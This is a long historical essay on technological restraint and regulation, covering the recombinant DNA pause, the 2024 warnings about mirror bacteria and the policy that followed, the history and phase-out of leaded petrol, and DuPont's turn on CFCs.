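Commercial interest in recombinant DNA began while the rules were still being written. Stanford applied for a patent on the Cohen–Boyer method in November 1974, during the pause. In April 1976, Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech to make drugs with the method. This was 21 months after Boyer signed the letter asking for restraint and two months before NIH issued its guidelines. Genentech and its academic partners made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and the company sold shares to the public in 1980.

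In 1974 the signatories had risked their research plans and reputations. A few years later, some leading biologists had shares in companies, and their universities had patents. The 10-litre limit was a minor nuisance in a university laboratory but a serious obstacle for a company that needed vats. Less than two years passed before anyone had a company to defend, which suggests how short Callander's race can be. But the federal bills failed when the firms employed very few people, so the industry can't have been the main obstacle. Academic scientists already had the organisation, expertise and prestige to resist them.

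### What Asilomar left out

Critics have long complained that Asilomar excluded the public. All five members of its organising committee were scientists, and their statement left each investigator to judge whether an experiment needed extra protection. Journalists attended, but the people who lived near the laboratories had no say. The Cambridge dispute suggests that excluding them worked against the scientists, because residents who learned of the risks later had no reason to trust an agreement they had not helped to make.

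The conference also set aside the use of the technique in weapons. Its statement deals almost entirely with accidents, and the remedy it proposes is better containment, which does not stop someone who wants an organism to escape. This was a serious gap, because the Soviet Union went on secretly developing biological weapons after countries agreed to ban them in 1972. But a broader agenda might have prevented any agreement, since the biologists could quickly change their own laboratory habits but had no power over armies. In their 1995 retrospective, *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer, who had both helped to organise the meeting, credit it with beginning an exceptional era for science and for public discussion of science policy. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* calls the conference's wider meaning controversial.

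### A warning about mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. Life uses only one form of most of them, building its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. None exists, and most estimates put the first one 10 to 30 years away.

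In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that nobody should make a mirror bacterium. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argues that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules and might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. Viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would mostly be unable to attack it. It could therefore spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. A mirror strain engineered to die outside the laboratory would not solve the problem, because someone else could remove the safeguard fairly easily.

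Scientists who call for a halt to work on mirror cells see little to lose by stopping. Mirror molecules are useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without a living mirror cell, so a substitute already exists. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, conclude that the costs of action are small.

Several of the 38 had worked towards the mirror life they now oppose. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded a grant to design and build mirror cells, worth $4 million according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) and $3 million according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Two of the 38, Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, had hoped to help create mirror life. Their change of mind makes the warning more credible, since people rarely exaggerate the dangers of their own project. But they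 gave up only a distant goal. They asked for no new restrictions on mirror molecules that are not aimed at building a bacterium, and the medical and commercial prospects lie in those molecules.

Other biologists are less worried. Andrew Ellington, who develops synthetic organisms at the University of Texas, told Scientific American that a mirror bacterium would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. Ireland also reports that the evidence on immune evasion is less certain than the evidence that existing antibiotics would fail. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, wants laboratories to test whether immune systems would detect a mirror bacterium, which they could do without building one. Scientists who warn about mirror life are in a better position than critics of many new technologies, because some of the evidence can be gathered before anyone takes the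 risk.

### What funders and governments have done since

Scientists responded quickly. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless later research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Two of the scientists who wrote the original warning said in Think Global Health that, to their knowledge, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the warning's analysis and supported its main findings. The German review is a more independent check than the workshop held by the US National Academies, which was sponsored by a fund through which the scientists behind the warning organise meetings.

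Funders have done less. Several in the United States have said they will not pay for work aimed at mirror life, while Britain's main research funder has added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Cuéllar and colleagues estimate that investing $500 million to $1 billion might speed up the creation of a mirror bacterium. Because few funders could pay that much, their refusals are useful, but one willing donor could still fund the work.

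International bodies have so far only made recommendations. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a precautionary worldwide moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in *Mirror Life*, proposed a forum where countries could agree on red lines. There is still no binding global ban, as The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* pointed out after a September 2026 conference in Singapore.

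The American government has gone furthest. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bars federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms to the definition. A scientist who fails to recognise and report such work can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar oversight, and according to another footnote, stopping all such research would take new legislation. The NIH guidelines of 1976 had the same weakness, which mattered more once companies had their own money.

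The remaining dispute is over which research to restrict. A mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machine that makes proteins in cells, would bring a mirror bacterium closer but might also make mirror drugs cheaper. Fady would rather nobody built one, though he could accept its use outside cells if nobody then put it into a living organism. People in the medical and biotechnology sectors worry that broad limits would stifle useful work. They already have products to protect, since more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid, and etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis patients, consists almost entirely of them.

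A ban on only the final step therefore costs almost nothing, but it leaves a determined group with little left to do. Banning earlier steps would be safer but would take income from more people. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) stress that governments must act before the first organism exists, because containing it afterwards may be impossible. John Glass, one of the 38, told Noema that he could imagine a future drug company promising to build completely safe mirror life. Such a company would be much easier to stop before it had investors.

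### Lists of technologies that people did not pursue

Two cases are weak evidence of how often restraint happens. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, collected dozens more in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). States considered or began some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. Edward Teller designed a bomb that would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Not all the delays were wise or even deliberate. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them.

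Maas finds that restraint has been more likely when a technology takes many steps to build, yields no benefit until the last step and belongs to a single institution, or when the public dislikes it. Mirror life takes many steps, but some of them already produce medicines, which makes it harder to stop than a weapon that is useless until complete.

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, by the research group AI Impacts, covers a narrower kind of case, in which someone could have expected to profit from a technology but passed it up because it would have harmed others. The project's three completed studies appear in the group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

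| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the climate | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the first experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
| Human challenge trials, which infect volunteers to test vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during the covid pandemic | Ethics boards get blamed for harm but little credit for benefits |

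These figures are very rough. AI Impacts' own summary, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, gives "many thousands" of lives for the vaccine case, which could mean far fewer than 100,000.

Small scientific communities had surprising influence. Geoengineering research was nearly taboo until the editor of a major climate journal defied the taboo in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold. Restraint could also sustain itself. Opponents of geoengineering experiments argued that nobody had shown the method to be safe, which nobody could do without experiments. Countries that built fewer nuclear plants, eventually including Germany, learned less about building them cheaply, and the high cost became another reason not to build.

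AI Impacts mainly doubts whether anyone was really tempted. Most of the gain from a quicker vaccine would have gone to people who avoided infection, not to Pfizer or Moderna. Diffuse benefits usually protect a risky technology, but in these cases they made restraint easier, because the people the technology would have helped did not fight for it. This weakens the claim that early restraint does little harm. Restraint may be politically easy because the people who lose are scattered or not yet ill, and still cause an enormous total loss.

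### Counting what nobody built

Any list of past cases of restraint depends on which ones its compiler can find. Maas points out that people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties, but a project that a committee cancelled gets a footnote at most. People may also assume in hindsight that an abandoned technology could never have worked. Both habits make restraint look rarer than it was.

The opposite mistake is to count technologies that would never have worked as examples of restraint. Suppose people considered 100 dangerous technologies, built 70, deliberately gave up 10 that would have worked, and dropped 20 that would not have. The true rate of restraint is then 10 out of the 80 workable technologies, or 12.5%. A historian who counts every cancelled project as restraint will get 30%. One who excludes the 20 unworkable technologies but finds records of only four of the ten deliberate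 cases will get about 5%. Because the real numbers are unknown, we can't tell which error is larger.

The lists also contain cases that only loosely qualify. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as risky, and a committee rejected the Soviet Union's early plan for a national computer network. AI Impacts deliberately chose promising examples, which is a sensible way to study how restraint works but can't show how common restraint is.

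Mirror life may become just as hard to classify. If nobody has made a mirror bacterium by 2060, it may be because funders refused to support the work or because the chemistry was too difficult. Ireland reports that scientists have scaled back or abandoned the American, Chinese and European projects that once had public money. That is fairly good evidence that they stopped trying, but not that they would have succeeded.

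## Leaded petrol, from the failed pause of 1925 to the phase-out

The makers of leaded petrol agreed to pause sales in May 1925, after Americans had already bought about 300 million gallons of it. Biologists, by contrast, paused their work on recombinant DNA before anyone had a product to sell. Sales of leaded petrol resumed in 1926, and it remained legal for cars in the United States until 1996. The eventual phase-out succeeded largely because carmakers needed unleaded fuel for their own reasons.

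### Why the makers chose lead

A petrol engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air, then lights it with a spark. Compressing the mixture more gets more work out of the same fuel, but past a certain point it burns dozens of times too fast. This makes a knocking sound and can damage the engine. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors, who worked under the inventor Charles Kettering, found that adding two to four grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of petrol stopped the knocking.

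Other substances also prevented engine knock. Kovarik (2005) points out in *Ethyl*, a history of the lead additive, that ethanol worked just as well at 10% to 20% of the fuel, and that some oil companies already sold blends containing benzene. Ford wrote in 1925 that ethanol reportedly cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to make. At that price, the ethanol in a gallon of blended fuel would have cost 1 to 4 cents and replaced some of the petrol, while the lead for a gallon cost about 1 cent.

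Lead was probably cheaper than ethanol, but patents gave its owners a stronger reason to prefer it. General Motors had patented the use of the additive, and Standard Oil of New Jersey had patented a better way of making it. In 1924 the two companies formed the Ethyl Corporation to sell it. Anyone could distil ethanol, and every gallon drivers used displaced a gallon that an oil company could have sold. Midgley calculated in 1923 that lead could capture a fifth of the petrol market and earn 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year.

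Scientists from several universities warned Midgley and Kettering of General Motors about the dangers of lead, and in 1922 the US Public Health Service asked whether leaded petrol might be a serious menace to health. Midgley answered that the company had considered the question very seriously but had no experimental data. General Motors therefore knew that lead might be dangerous, although Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, attribute the choice of lead to its low price and to ignorance of its dangers.

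### The pause of 1925

In October 1924 workers at a new Standard Oil plant in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and became violent, and five died within a week. Other workers had already died at plants run by General Motors and the chemical company DuPont. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol. On 5 May 1925 Ethyl suspended sales everywhere.

Two weeks later the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, head of the Public Health Service, brought more than 100 people from industry, government, universities and trade unions to Washington. He told them that no federal law would let his agency control the additive even if it proved harmful, according to the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). His agency had also lacked the money to investigate it, so the Bureau of Mines had run the animal experiments, under a contract that let General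 Motors control the release of the results. The conference called for a committee of seven experts and an investigation paid for entirely from public funds, with an answer by 1 January if possible.

The committee first met on 15 June 1925 and signed its report on 17 January 1926. Seven months was too short to expose people to leaded petrol and follow their health, so investigators went to Ohio, where drivers had used the fuel longest. The doctors did not know which of the 252 men they examined had been exposed to leaded petrol.

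| Group | Men | Signs of lead in the body |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers using ordinary petrol | 36 | 12% had abnormal red blood cells |
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 | The same |
| Garage workers handling ordinary petrol | 21 | Slightly more than drivers |
| Garage workers handling leaded petrol | 57 | More again, and 15% excreted a lot of lead |
| Factory workers exposed to lead dust | 61 | Over 90% had abnormal cells, and over 80% excreted a lot of lead |

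The committee found no recognisable lead poisoning in any of the 134 men who drove vehicles running on leaded petrol or handled the fuel, so it saw "no good grounds" for a ban, according to *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926), which the U.S. Public Health Service published.

The study was careful for its time, but it could not settle the question. If leaded petrol had made one in 100 exposed men visibly ill within two years, a sample of 134 would still have had about a one in four chance of including no cases. The typical exposure was only about two years, too short to reveal slow damage, and the sample included no women or children. The committee based its estimate of how much lead traffic would put into the air on a test in Ethyl's own laboratory, in which 70% of the lead appeared to stay in the engine. Lead levels measured in city air in the 1960s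 were far higher than the committee had expected.

The seven experts knew of some of these limits. They warned that longer use might cause chronic disease in susceptible people and urged Congress to fund further research. A second conference adopted their report unanimously, and Ethyl resumed sales.

### Who had to prove what

At the 1925 conference the two sides disagreed about what to do while nobody knew whether leaded petrol was safe for the public. Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that adding lead to all American petrol would scatter 50,000 tons of it over the country every year, and he thought this should be proved harmless first. Robert Kehoe, who ran Ethyl's medical research, promised that the industry would withdraw the product at once if anyone demonstrated an actual hazard. But he said in the discussion, which the U.S. Public Health Service published, that it should not be discarded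 on the basis of opinions.

Kehoe's standard prevailed by default. There was no federal law, so the additive was legal until somebody could show that it was harming the public. The committee had asked for publicly funded research, but without public money, the additive's sellers were best placed to look for harm. Kehoe, Thamann and colleagues (1928) took up the follow-up instead in *A Study of the Health Hazards Associated with the Distribution and Use*, while Kehoe was Ethyl's medical director. For the next four decades the lead industry paid for nearly all research on the subject.

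Kehoe found lead in almost everybody, including people he believed had never been exposed to leaded petrol. He concluded that some lead in the body was natural, and that it did not harm adults below about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had come across lead contamination while trying to measure the age of the earth, argued that everybody carried lead because everybody was contaminated, and that the air of the northern hemisphere contained 1,000 times the natural amount. Patterson lost his research funding, and Kovarik reports that oil industry members of a university board pressed his dean to dismiss him.

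The public had no paid advocate in 1925. Ethyl, DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey sent 15 people to the Washington conference. Their best-known critics were two professors, the industrial poisons expert Alice Hamilton of Harvard and the physiologist Yandell Henderson of Yale. Henderson told the meeting that he and his colleagues had come at their own expense and hoped to finish that evening. The meeting did finish that day, without examining substitutes, although a newspaper reported that the organisers had planned for four or five days. This illustrates Olson's problem, since companies that expected tens of millions of dollars a year were opposed by professors who wanted to get back to work.

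*Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes a speech from April 1925 in which Henderson correctly predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed. He wanted Congress to give health officials the same powers over such products that other officials already had over food. Without those powers, the pause depended on Ethyl's goodwill, and nobody had agreed how much evidence of safety would be enough to end it. By 1973, about 200,000 tons of lead a year went into American petrol, four times the amount that had worried Aub.

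### Carmakers change sides

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut three exhaust pollutants, not including lead, by about 90%. General Motors favoured the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust system that turns these pollutants into less harmful gases. Lead ruins the converter by coating the metal surfaces where the reactions take place. General Motors, which had introduced leaded petrol, therefore had a strong reason to want it gone. It also no longer owned shares in Ethyl, which it and Standard Oil had sold in 1962.

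Refiners had to bear the cost of supplying unleaded petrol. In January 1973 the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered larger filling stations to offer it by July 1974. Oil companies sued and lost on nearly every point. In *Amoco Oil Company v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Wright (1974) wrote that making petrol without lead was neither difficult nor very expensive. The companies' main expense was cleaning or replacing pipes, tanks and lorries that decades of leaded fuel had contaminated.

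According to EDF (2011), an environmental campaign group, industry representatives told EPA that reducing lead would make petrol unaffordable and leave the industry unable to pay for oil exploration. EPA later estimated that the lead in a gallon was worth less than 2 cents to refiners.

From the 1975 model year, most new cars had catalytic converters and needed unleaded petrol. Lock-in had protected leaded petrol for half a century, but demand now shifted to unleaded as new cars replaced old ones, and no politician had to win another vote for this to continue.

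### The 1976 ruling on uncertain harm

EPA was slower to restrict lead on health grounds. This time the public had an advocate, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group with its own lawyers. NRDC sued, and in October 1973 the court gave EPA 30 days to decide. The agency then ordered refiners to cut the average lead content of all their petrol to 0.5 grams a gallon over five years.

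Ethyl, DuPont and others challenged the order. A panel of three judges sided with them, and Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975) summarises the proof the panel required. EPA had to show that exhaust added a measurable amount of lead to people's bodies, and that this amount by itself caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population. People also absorb lead from food and old paint, and once it is in the blood nobody can tell where it came from. Very few pollutants with several sources could have been regulated under such a test.

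In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the full D.C. Circuit reversed the decision by five votes to four. The majority held that Congress had let EPA act against additives that "will endanger" health, and that people can be in danger before anyone is hurt. A significant risk of harm was enough to justify a rule, and the more severe the possible harm, the less likely it had to be. EPA could also consider lead from petrol together with lead from other sources.

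The ruling did not go as far as Aub had wanted, because EPA still had to produce evidence. But the makers could no longer win just by pointing out what nobody had proved. Bridbord and Hanson, who drafted the rule, give much of the credit for it to independent scientists and to research that did not depend on the industry (*A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, 2009). If one judge had voted the other way, catalytic converters would still have ended the use of leaded petrol, but several years later.

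### Extra time for small refiners

Without lead, a refinery needs other ways to prevent knocking, such as equipment that rearranges the molecules in petrol. Small refineries often lacked this equipment, and it cost them more per gallon than it cost large refineries. When the limits on lead took effect in October 1979, after several postponements, EPA set looser ones for small refineries, and about 60% of refineries counted as small. Large refineries had to reach 0.5 grams of lead per gallon within a year or so, while the smallest could use 2.65.

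A refinery making 5,000 barrels of petrol a day could therefore add about 450 kilograms more lead every day than the standard for large refineries would have allowed. This grandfathering also gave firms a reason to stay small. Federal oil price controls already favoured small refineries, and between 1973 and 1981 the total number of refineries rose from 268 to 324.

In August 1981 the Reagan administration began a review of the lead rules that was widely expected to weaken them. Fourteen months later the EPA tightened them instead. Loeb, in *Leading the Charge*, is most surprised that many refiners who had opposed lead rules since the 1920s came to oppose deregulation. Newell and Rogers explain that several large companies had already paid for equipment to replace lead, so they stood to gain if the rules stayed and their small competitors lost their exemptions. The largest maker of ozone-destroying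 CFCs later came to support a ban for a similar reason. New evidence from federal health scientists also made it harder for the administration to relax the lead rules.

The 1982 rules limited leaded petrol to 1.1 grams of lead per gallon and ended the special limits for small refineries by mid-1983. In return, small refineries could pay to avoid part of the burden.

### How refineries traded lead

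A refinery that used less lead than its limit earned credits, which it could sell to a refinery that used more. Suppose two refineries each make 10 million gallons of leaded petrol in a quarter, with 1.1 grams of lead a gallon, so each uses 11 million grams. The limit then falls to 0.5 grams a gallon, as it did in July 1985, and each must remove 6 million grams. One refinery is modern and can do this for 2 cents a gram, while the other is old and has to spend 5 cents. If they can trade, the modern refinery removes an extra 2 million grams and sells the credits to the old one for 3.5 cents a gram.

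| | Modern refinery | Old refinery | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead used without trading | 5 million grams | 5 million grams | 10 million grams |
| Cost without trading | $120,000 | $300,000 | $420,000 |
| Lead used with trading | 3 million grams | 7 million grams | 10 million grams |
| Cost of removing lead with trading | $160,000 | $200,000 | $360,000 |
| Payment for credits | Receives $70,000 | Pays $70,000 | – |
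| Final cost with trading | $90,000 | $270,000 | $360,000 |

Each refinery saves $30,000, and drivers burn the same amount of lead. Which refinery uses the lead matters little, because lead harms people where they drive rather than near the refinery.

From 1985 refineries could also bank credits for later use. The limit was due to fall to 0.1 grams a gallon in January 1986, which would allow the modern refinery only 1 million grams a quarter. If it had saved its 2 million credits instead of selling them, it could have used 0.3 grams a gallon for one more quarter while it finished installing equipment. Banking gave refineries a reason to remove some lead sooner, without changing the total amount.

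Refineries traded and banked lead credits heavily. Traded credits rose from about 7% of all the lead used in mid-1983 to more than 50% in mid-1987. Refineries banked 10.6 billion grams in 1985, although EPA had expected no more than 9.1 billion. The agency had predicted that banking would save up to $226 million, and Newell and Rogers think the real figure was higher. They also cite an estimate that the whole scheme saved hundreds of millions of dollars. The savings can't be calculated more exactly because EPA did not systematically collect credit prices.

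Kerr and Newell (2003), in *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption*, followed American refineries from 1971 to 1995 to see when they installed equipment that could replace lead. Stricter limits led more of them to install it. When refineries could trade instead of each having to meet the limit alone, investment shifted towards those that could cut lead more cheaply. The study does not show that trading increased total investment, and a rigid limit might have produced more by forcing every refinery to buy equipment.

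### Cheating and extra lead

The limit applied to the amount of lead in each gallon, not to the total, which created a loophole that EPA had not foreseen. Suppose a filling station buys 10,000 gallons of petrol with 1.1 grams of lead in each and mixes in 1,000 gallons of alcohol. The rules allow 12,100 grams of lead in the resulting 11,000 gallons, but the fuel contains only 11,000 grams. The station can sell the other 1,100 grams as credits to a refinery, which may then use that much more lead. Alcohol was therefore helping refineries keep using lead, although ethanol could have replaced it in the 1920s. By early 1985 about 300 such blenders were reporting trades, and a year later there were twice as many.

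Other credits were fraudulent. Some firms claimed them for petrol nobody had made, and a false credit could change hands several times before EPA noticed. The agency had expected violations mainly from a few large refiners, but most came from many small ones. By the end of 1986 it had issued 71 violation notices and proposed $17.8 million in penalties. After it began auditing suspect refineries, it issued 17 more notices in 1987 and proposed over $54 million in penalties.

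Trading within the rules could also add some lead, because several large refineries were already using less than the limit allowed before they could sell credits. Without trading, nobody would have used the difference, but trading let them sell it to refineries that would.

### What the phase-out cost and saved

Before it set the limit of 0.1 grams, EPA compared the costs with the benefits. For 1986 it expected the following, in 1983 dollars:

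| | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Fewer heart attacks, strokes and cases of high blood pressure in men aged 40 to 59 | 5,897 |
| Lower car maintenance and fuel costs | 1,101 |
| Less medical treatment and remedial teaching for children | 600 |
| Less of other pollutants | 222 |
| **Total benefits** | **7,821** |
| **Extra cost of refining** | **608** |

Even without the blood pressure estimate, which relied on recent research, the benefits were about three times the cost. Motorists alone would save more on repairs and fuel than refiners would spend. The figure for children is low because EPA counted only the cost of treatment and extra teaching, not the lifelong effects of lower intelligence.

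The limits on refineries accounted for about 36% of the fall in lead from petrol between 1979 and 1988, or more than half a million tons. Most of the rest came from the replacement of old cars, so catalytic converters reduced lead more than the health rules did. In the mid-1970s young American children averaged 16.5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. Kehoe would have considered that safe, but by the early 1990s health officials regarded 10 as too much. By 1996 the average had fallen to 3.6, partly because paint and food cans also contained less lead.

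Congress banned the last leaded petrol for road vehicles from January 1996. The EPA had calculated in 1985 that a full ban would be worthwhile as early as 1988, but it waited to avoid damaging older engines. The government did not compensate the additive makers, who had more than 20 years to adjust and could sell abroad.

### Exports and the end of leaded petrol

As American demand shrank, the additive makers relied more on exports to poorer countries with weaker rules. These sales reduced the makers' losses but harmed the health of people there. Many refineries in these countries, like small American ones, had old equipment and little money to replace it. EPA's *Implementer's Guide to Phasing Out Lead in Gasoline* lists uncertainty about substitutes, costs and effects on older vehicles among the main obstacles. Companies selling lead additives had little reason to clear up that uncertainty.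 In 2010 Innospec, by then the main remaining maker, pleaded guilty in American and British courts to bribery offences, including payments to officials in Iraq and Indonesia to protect its sales of the additive.

Most of Europe stopped selling leaded petrol by 2000. In 2001, 25 African countries agreed in Dakar on a plan to phase it out. NRDC joined the international campaign, which it describes in *Getting the Lead Out of Gasoline Around the Globe*. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a systematic review, credits a partnership led by two United Nations agencies with completing the phase-out. By then rich countries had used substitutes for lead for decades, so the campaigners mostly had to supply advice and reassurance.

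Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, almost 99 years after the Public Health Service first wrote to General Motors. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

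## CFCs, whose largest producer came to support the ban

DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) when it called for an end to them in March 1988, whereas General Motors turned against leaded petrol only after selling its share of the business. Six months before DuPont's announcement, governments had agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production. Within a decade of the treaty, production and consumption had fallen by more than 80%. Researchers still disagree about why DuPont stopped resisting and whether the treaty was easy because replacements already existed.

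### What CFCs do to ozone

Thomas Midgley, who had found the lead additive, also led the General Motors team that developed CFCs as refrigerants in 1928. Earlier refrigerators used gases that could poison people or catch fire. CFCs did neither and were cheap, so manufacturers also began using them to propel sprays, blow bubbles into plastic foam and clean circuit boards.

CFCs circulate near the ground for decades without reacting. When they reach the stratosphere, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, as NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) explains. A chlorine atom removes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, transfers it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone, so a single chlorine atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts, so the benefit of protecting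 it is extremely diffuse.

Because CFCs last so long, they keep accumulating even if production stays level. In 1986 EPA officials said that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from building up.

### DuPont's resistance, 1974 to 1985

In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, published the theory that CFCs deplete the ozone layer. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces the response of DuPont, which owned more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. The company helped pay for university research, asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results, and promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. It also warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 Americans.

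In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other consumer brands followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Consumers could switch cheaply to pump sprays, but American producers lost about a fifth of the world market, while European producers went on selling CFCs for sprays. American factories could now make more CFCs than they could sell, and prices didn't rise in real terms for over a decade.

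In 1980 EPA proposed extending the limits to other uses. DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a group of producers and users that opposed the plan. The Alliance had little to do because the Reagan administration disliked new regulation, the public had lost interest once the sprays were gone, and the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of ozone loss from well over 10% to between 2% and 4%.

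DuPont then stopped funding its research on CFC substitutes. Its chemists had identified several by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive. Richard Heckert, later the company's chairman, wrote that the substitutes could never compete on price. Customers had no reason to pay several times as much for a new refrigerant while CFCs remained legal.

### From a limit to a phase-out

In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. Existing models had predicted a slow decline, and nobody could yet say whether CFCs were the cause. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began to model what would happen if CFC production kept growing. They found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Senior managers accepted their advice that production should not rise above its existing level.

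The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy announced in September 1986 that it would support international limits, and DuPont followed. Industry also conceded that substitutes could be ready in about five years if companies had an incentive to develop them, which removed one of its best arguments for delay. DuPont still wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while EPA wanted ten. The company came to support the Montreal Protocol's 50% cut because it feared that Congress or EPA would otherwise impose stricter limits on American firms alone.

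On 22 February 1988, three senators reminded DuPont of its promise from the 1970s. Heckert replied on 4 March that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic reductions, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. Less than two weeks later, an international panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had already declined by 1.7% to 3% over the northern hemisphere. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. On 24 March, Heckert wrote to the senators again to say that DuPont would aim for a total phase-out.

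He gave no date. DuPont sold about $600 million of CFCs a year, as the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported, and it hoped to have alternatives for refrigeration within five years. CFCs made up only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, so the conflict was never existential for the company, in the terms Colgan and colleagues use for climate politics.

### Why DuPont changed its mind

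Maxwell and Briscoe stress DuPont's profit motive. DuPont earned little from the two main CFCs, on which it had to give large customers steep discounts. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large chemical companies had the skill and capital to make them. If customers bought 70% less of the new chemicals than they had of CFCs but paid five times the price, revenue would rise by half. Customers would probably accept the higher price because refrigerant is a tiny part of the cost of a refrigerator. If a $500 refrigerator contains $1 worth of CFC, a substitute at ten times the price adds only $9.

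DuPont could not create this market by itself, because a competitor could have kept selling CFCs. It needed governments to remove the cheaper product everywhere. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle called alliances of this kind "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists campaign to close bars on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers quietly benefit because they sell illegal alcohol when the bars are shut. A politician can defend the law on moral grounds and satisfy both groups. In the CFC case, environmental groups supplied the moral argument and DuPont stood to profit. Critics now suspect AI firms that ask for regulation of the same motive.

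The profit explanation does not fit the timing well. If DuPont had been eager for a ban, it would not have dropped its research on substitutes, asked for a transition of up to 30 years, or refused a phase-out on 4 March. Its managers testified that nobody discussed money in the week of the reversal, but this evidence is weakened by the fact that they had already worked out the commercial consequences in 1986. Some observers have suggested that expiring CFC patents drove the decision, but company officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that the patents played no part.

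The political scientist Peter Haas gave scientists much more of the credit in 1992. He attributed the treaty largely to an "epistemic community", a network of experts who agreed about the problem and could act on it from positions in governments and international bodies. The timing fits his account well. DuPont relaxed when forecasts of ozone loss fell, accepted a limit after its own scientists ran the models, and gave up CFCs within days of the panel's report.

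But European producers had the same long-term interest in selling new chemicals and access to the same science, and at first they would accept only limits that left room for growth. So neither science nor future profit explains why DuPont moved before they did. Unlike them, DuPont faced a serious threat of strict domestic law and had already lost most of its spray business, while European firms were still earning money from theirs. European producers also suspected that DuPont had secretly found a substitute.

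Robert Falkner, who studies business in international politics, pays more attention to the firms that bought CFCs. Johnson Wax had shown in 1975 that customers could shrink the market before any law did. After 1987, electronics companies switched from CFC solvents to water-based cleaning, or to processes that needed no cleaning, without waiting for DuPont to offer a replacement. This took away the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. However, a manager at one of these companies said they moved because a ban was coming sooner or later. The users' actions therefore better explain the speed of the phase-out than the decision to have one.

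DuPont was probably willing to accept a ban on CFCs because of profit, though the science explains the timing. Its later behaviour supports the role of profit. In 1991, with substitutes on the way, its executives urged the EPA to bring the deadline forward, now emphasising the risks of delay instead of the uncertainty of the science.

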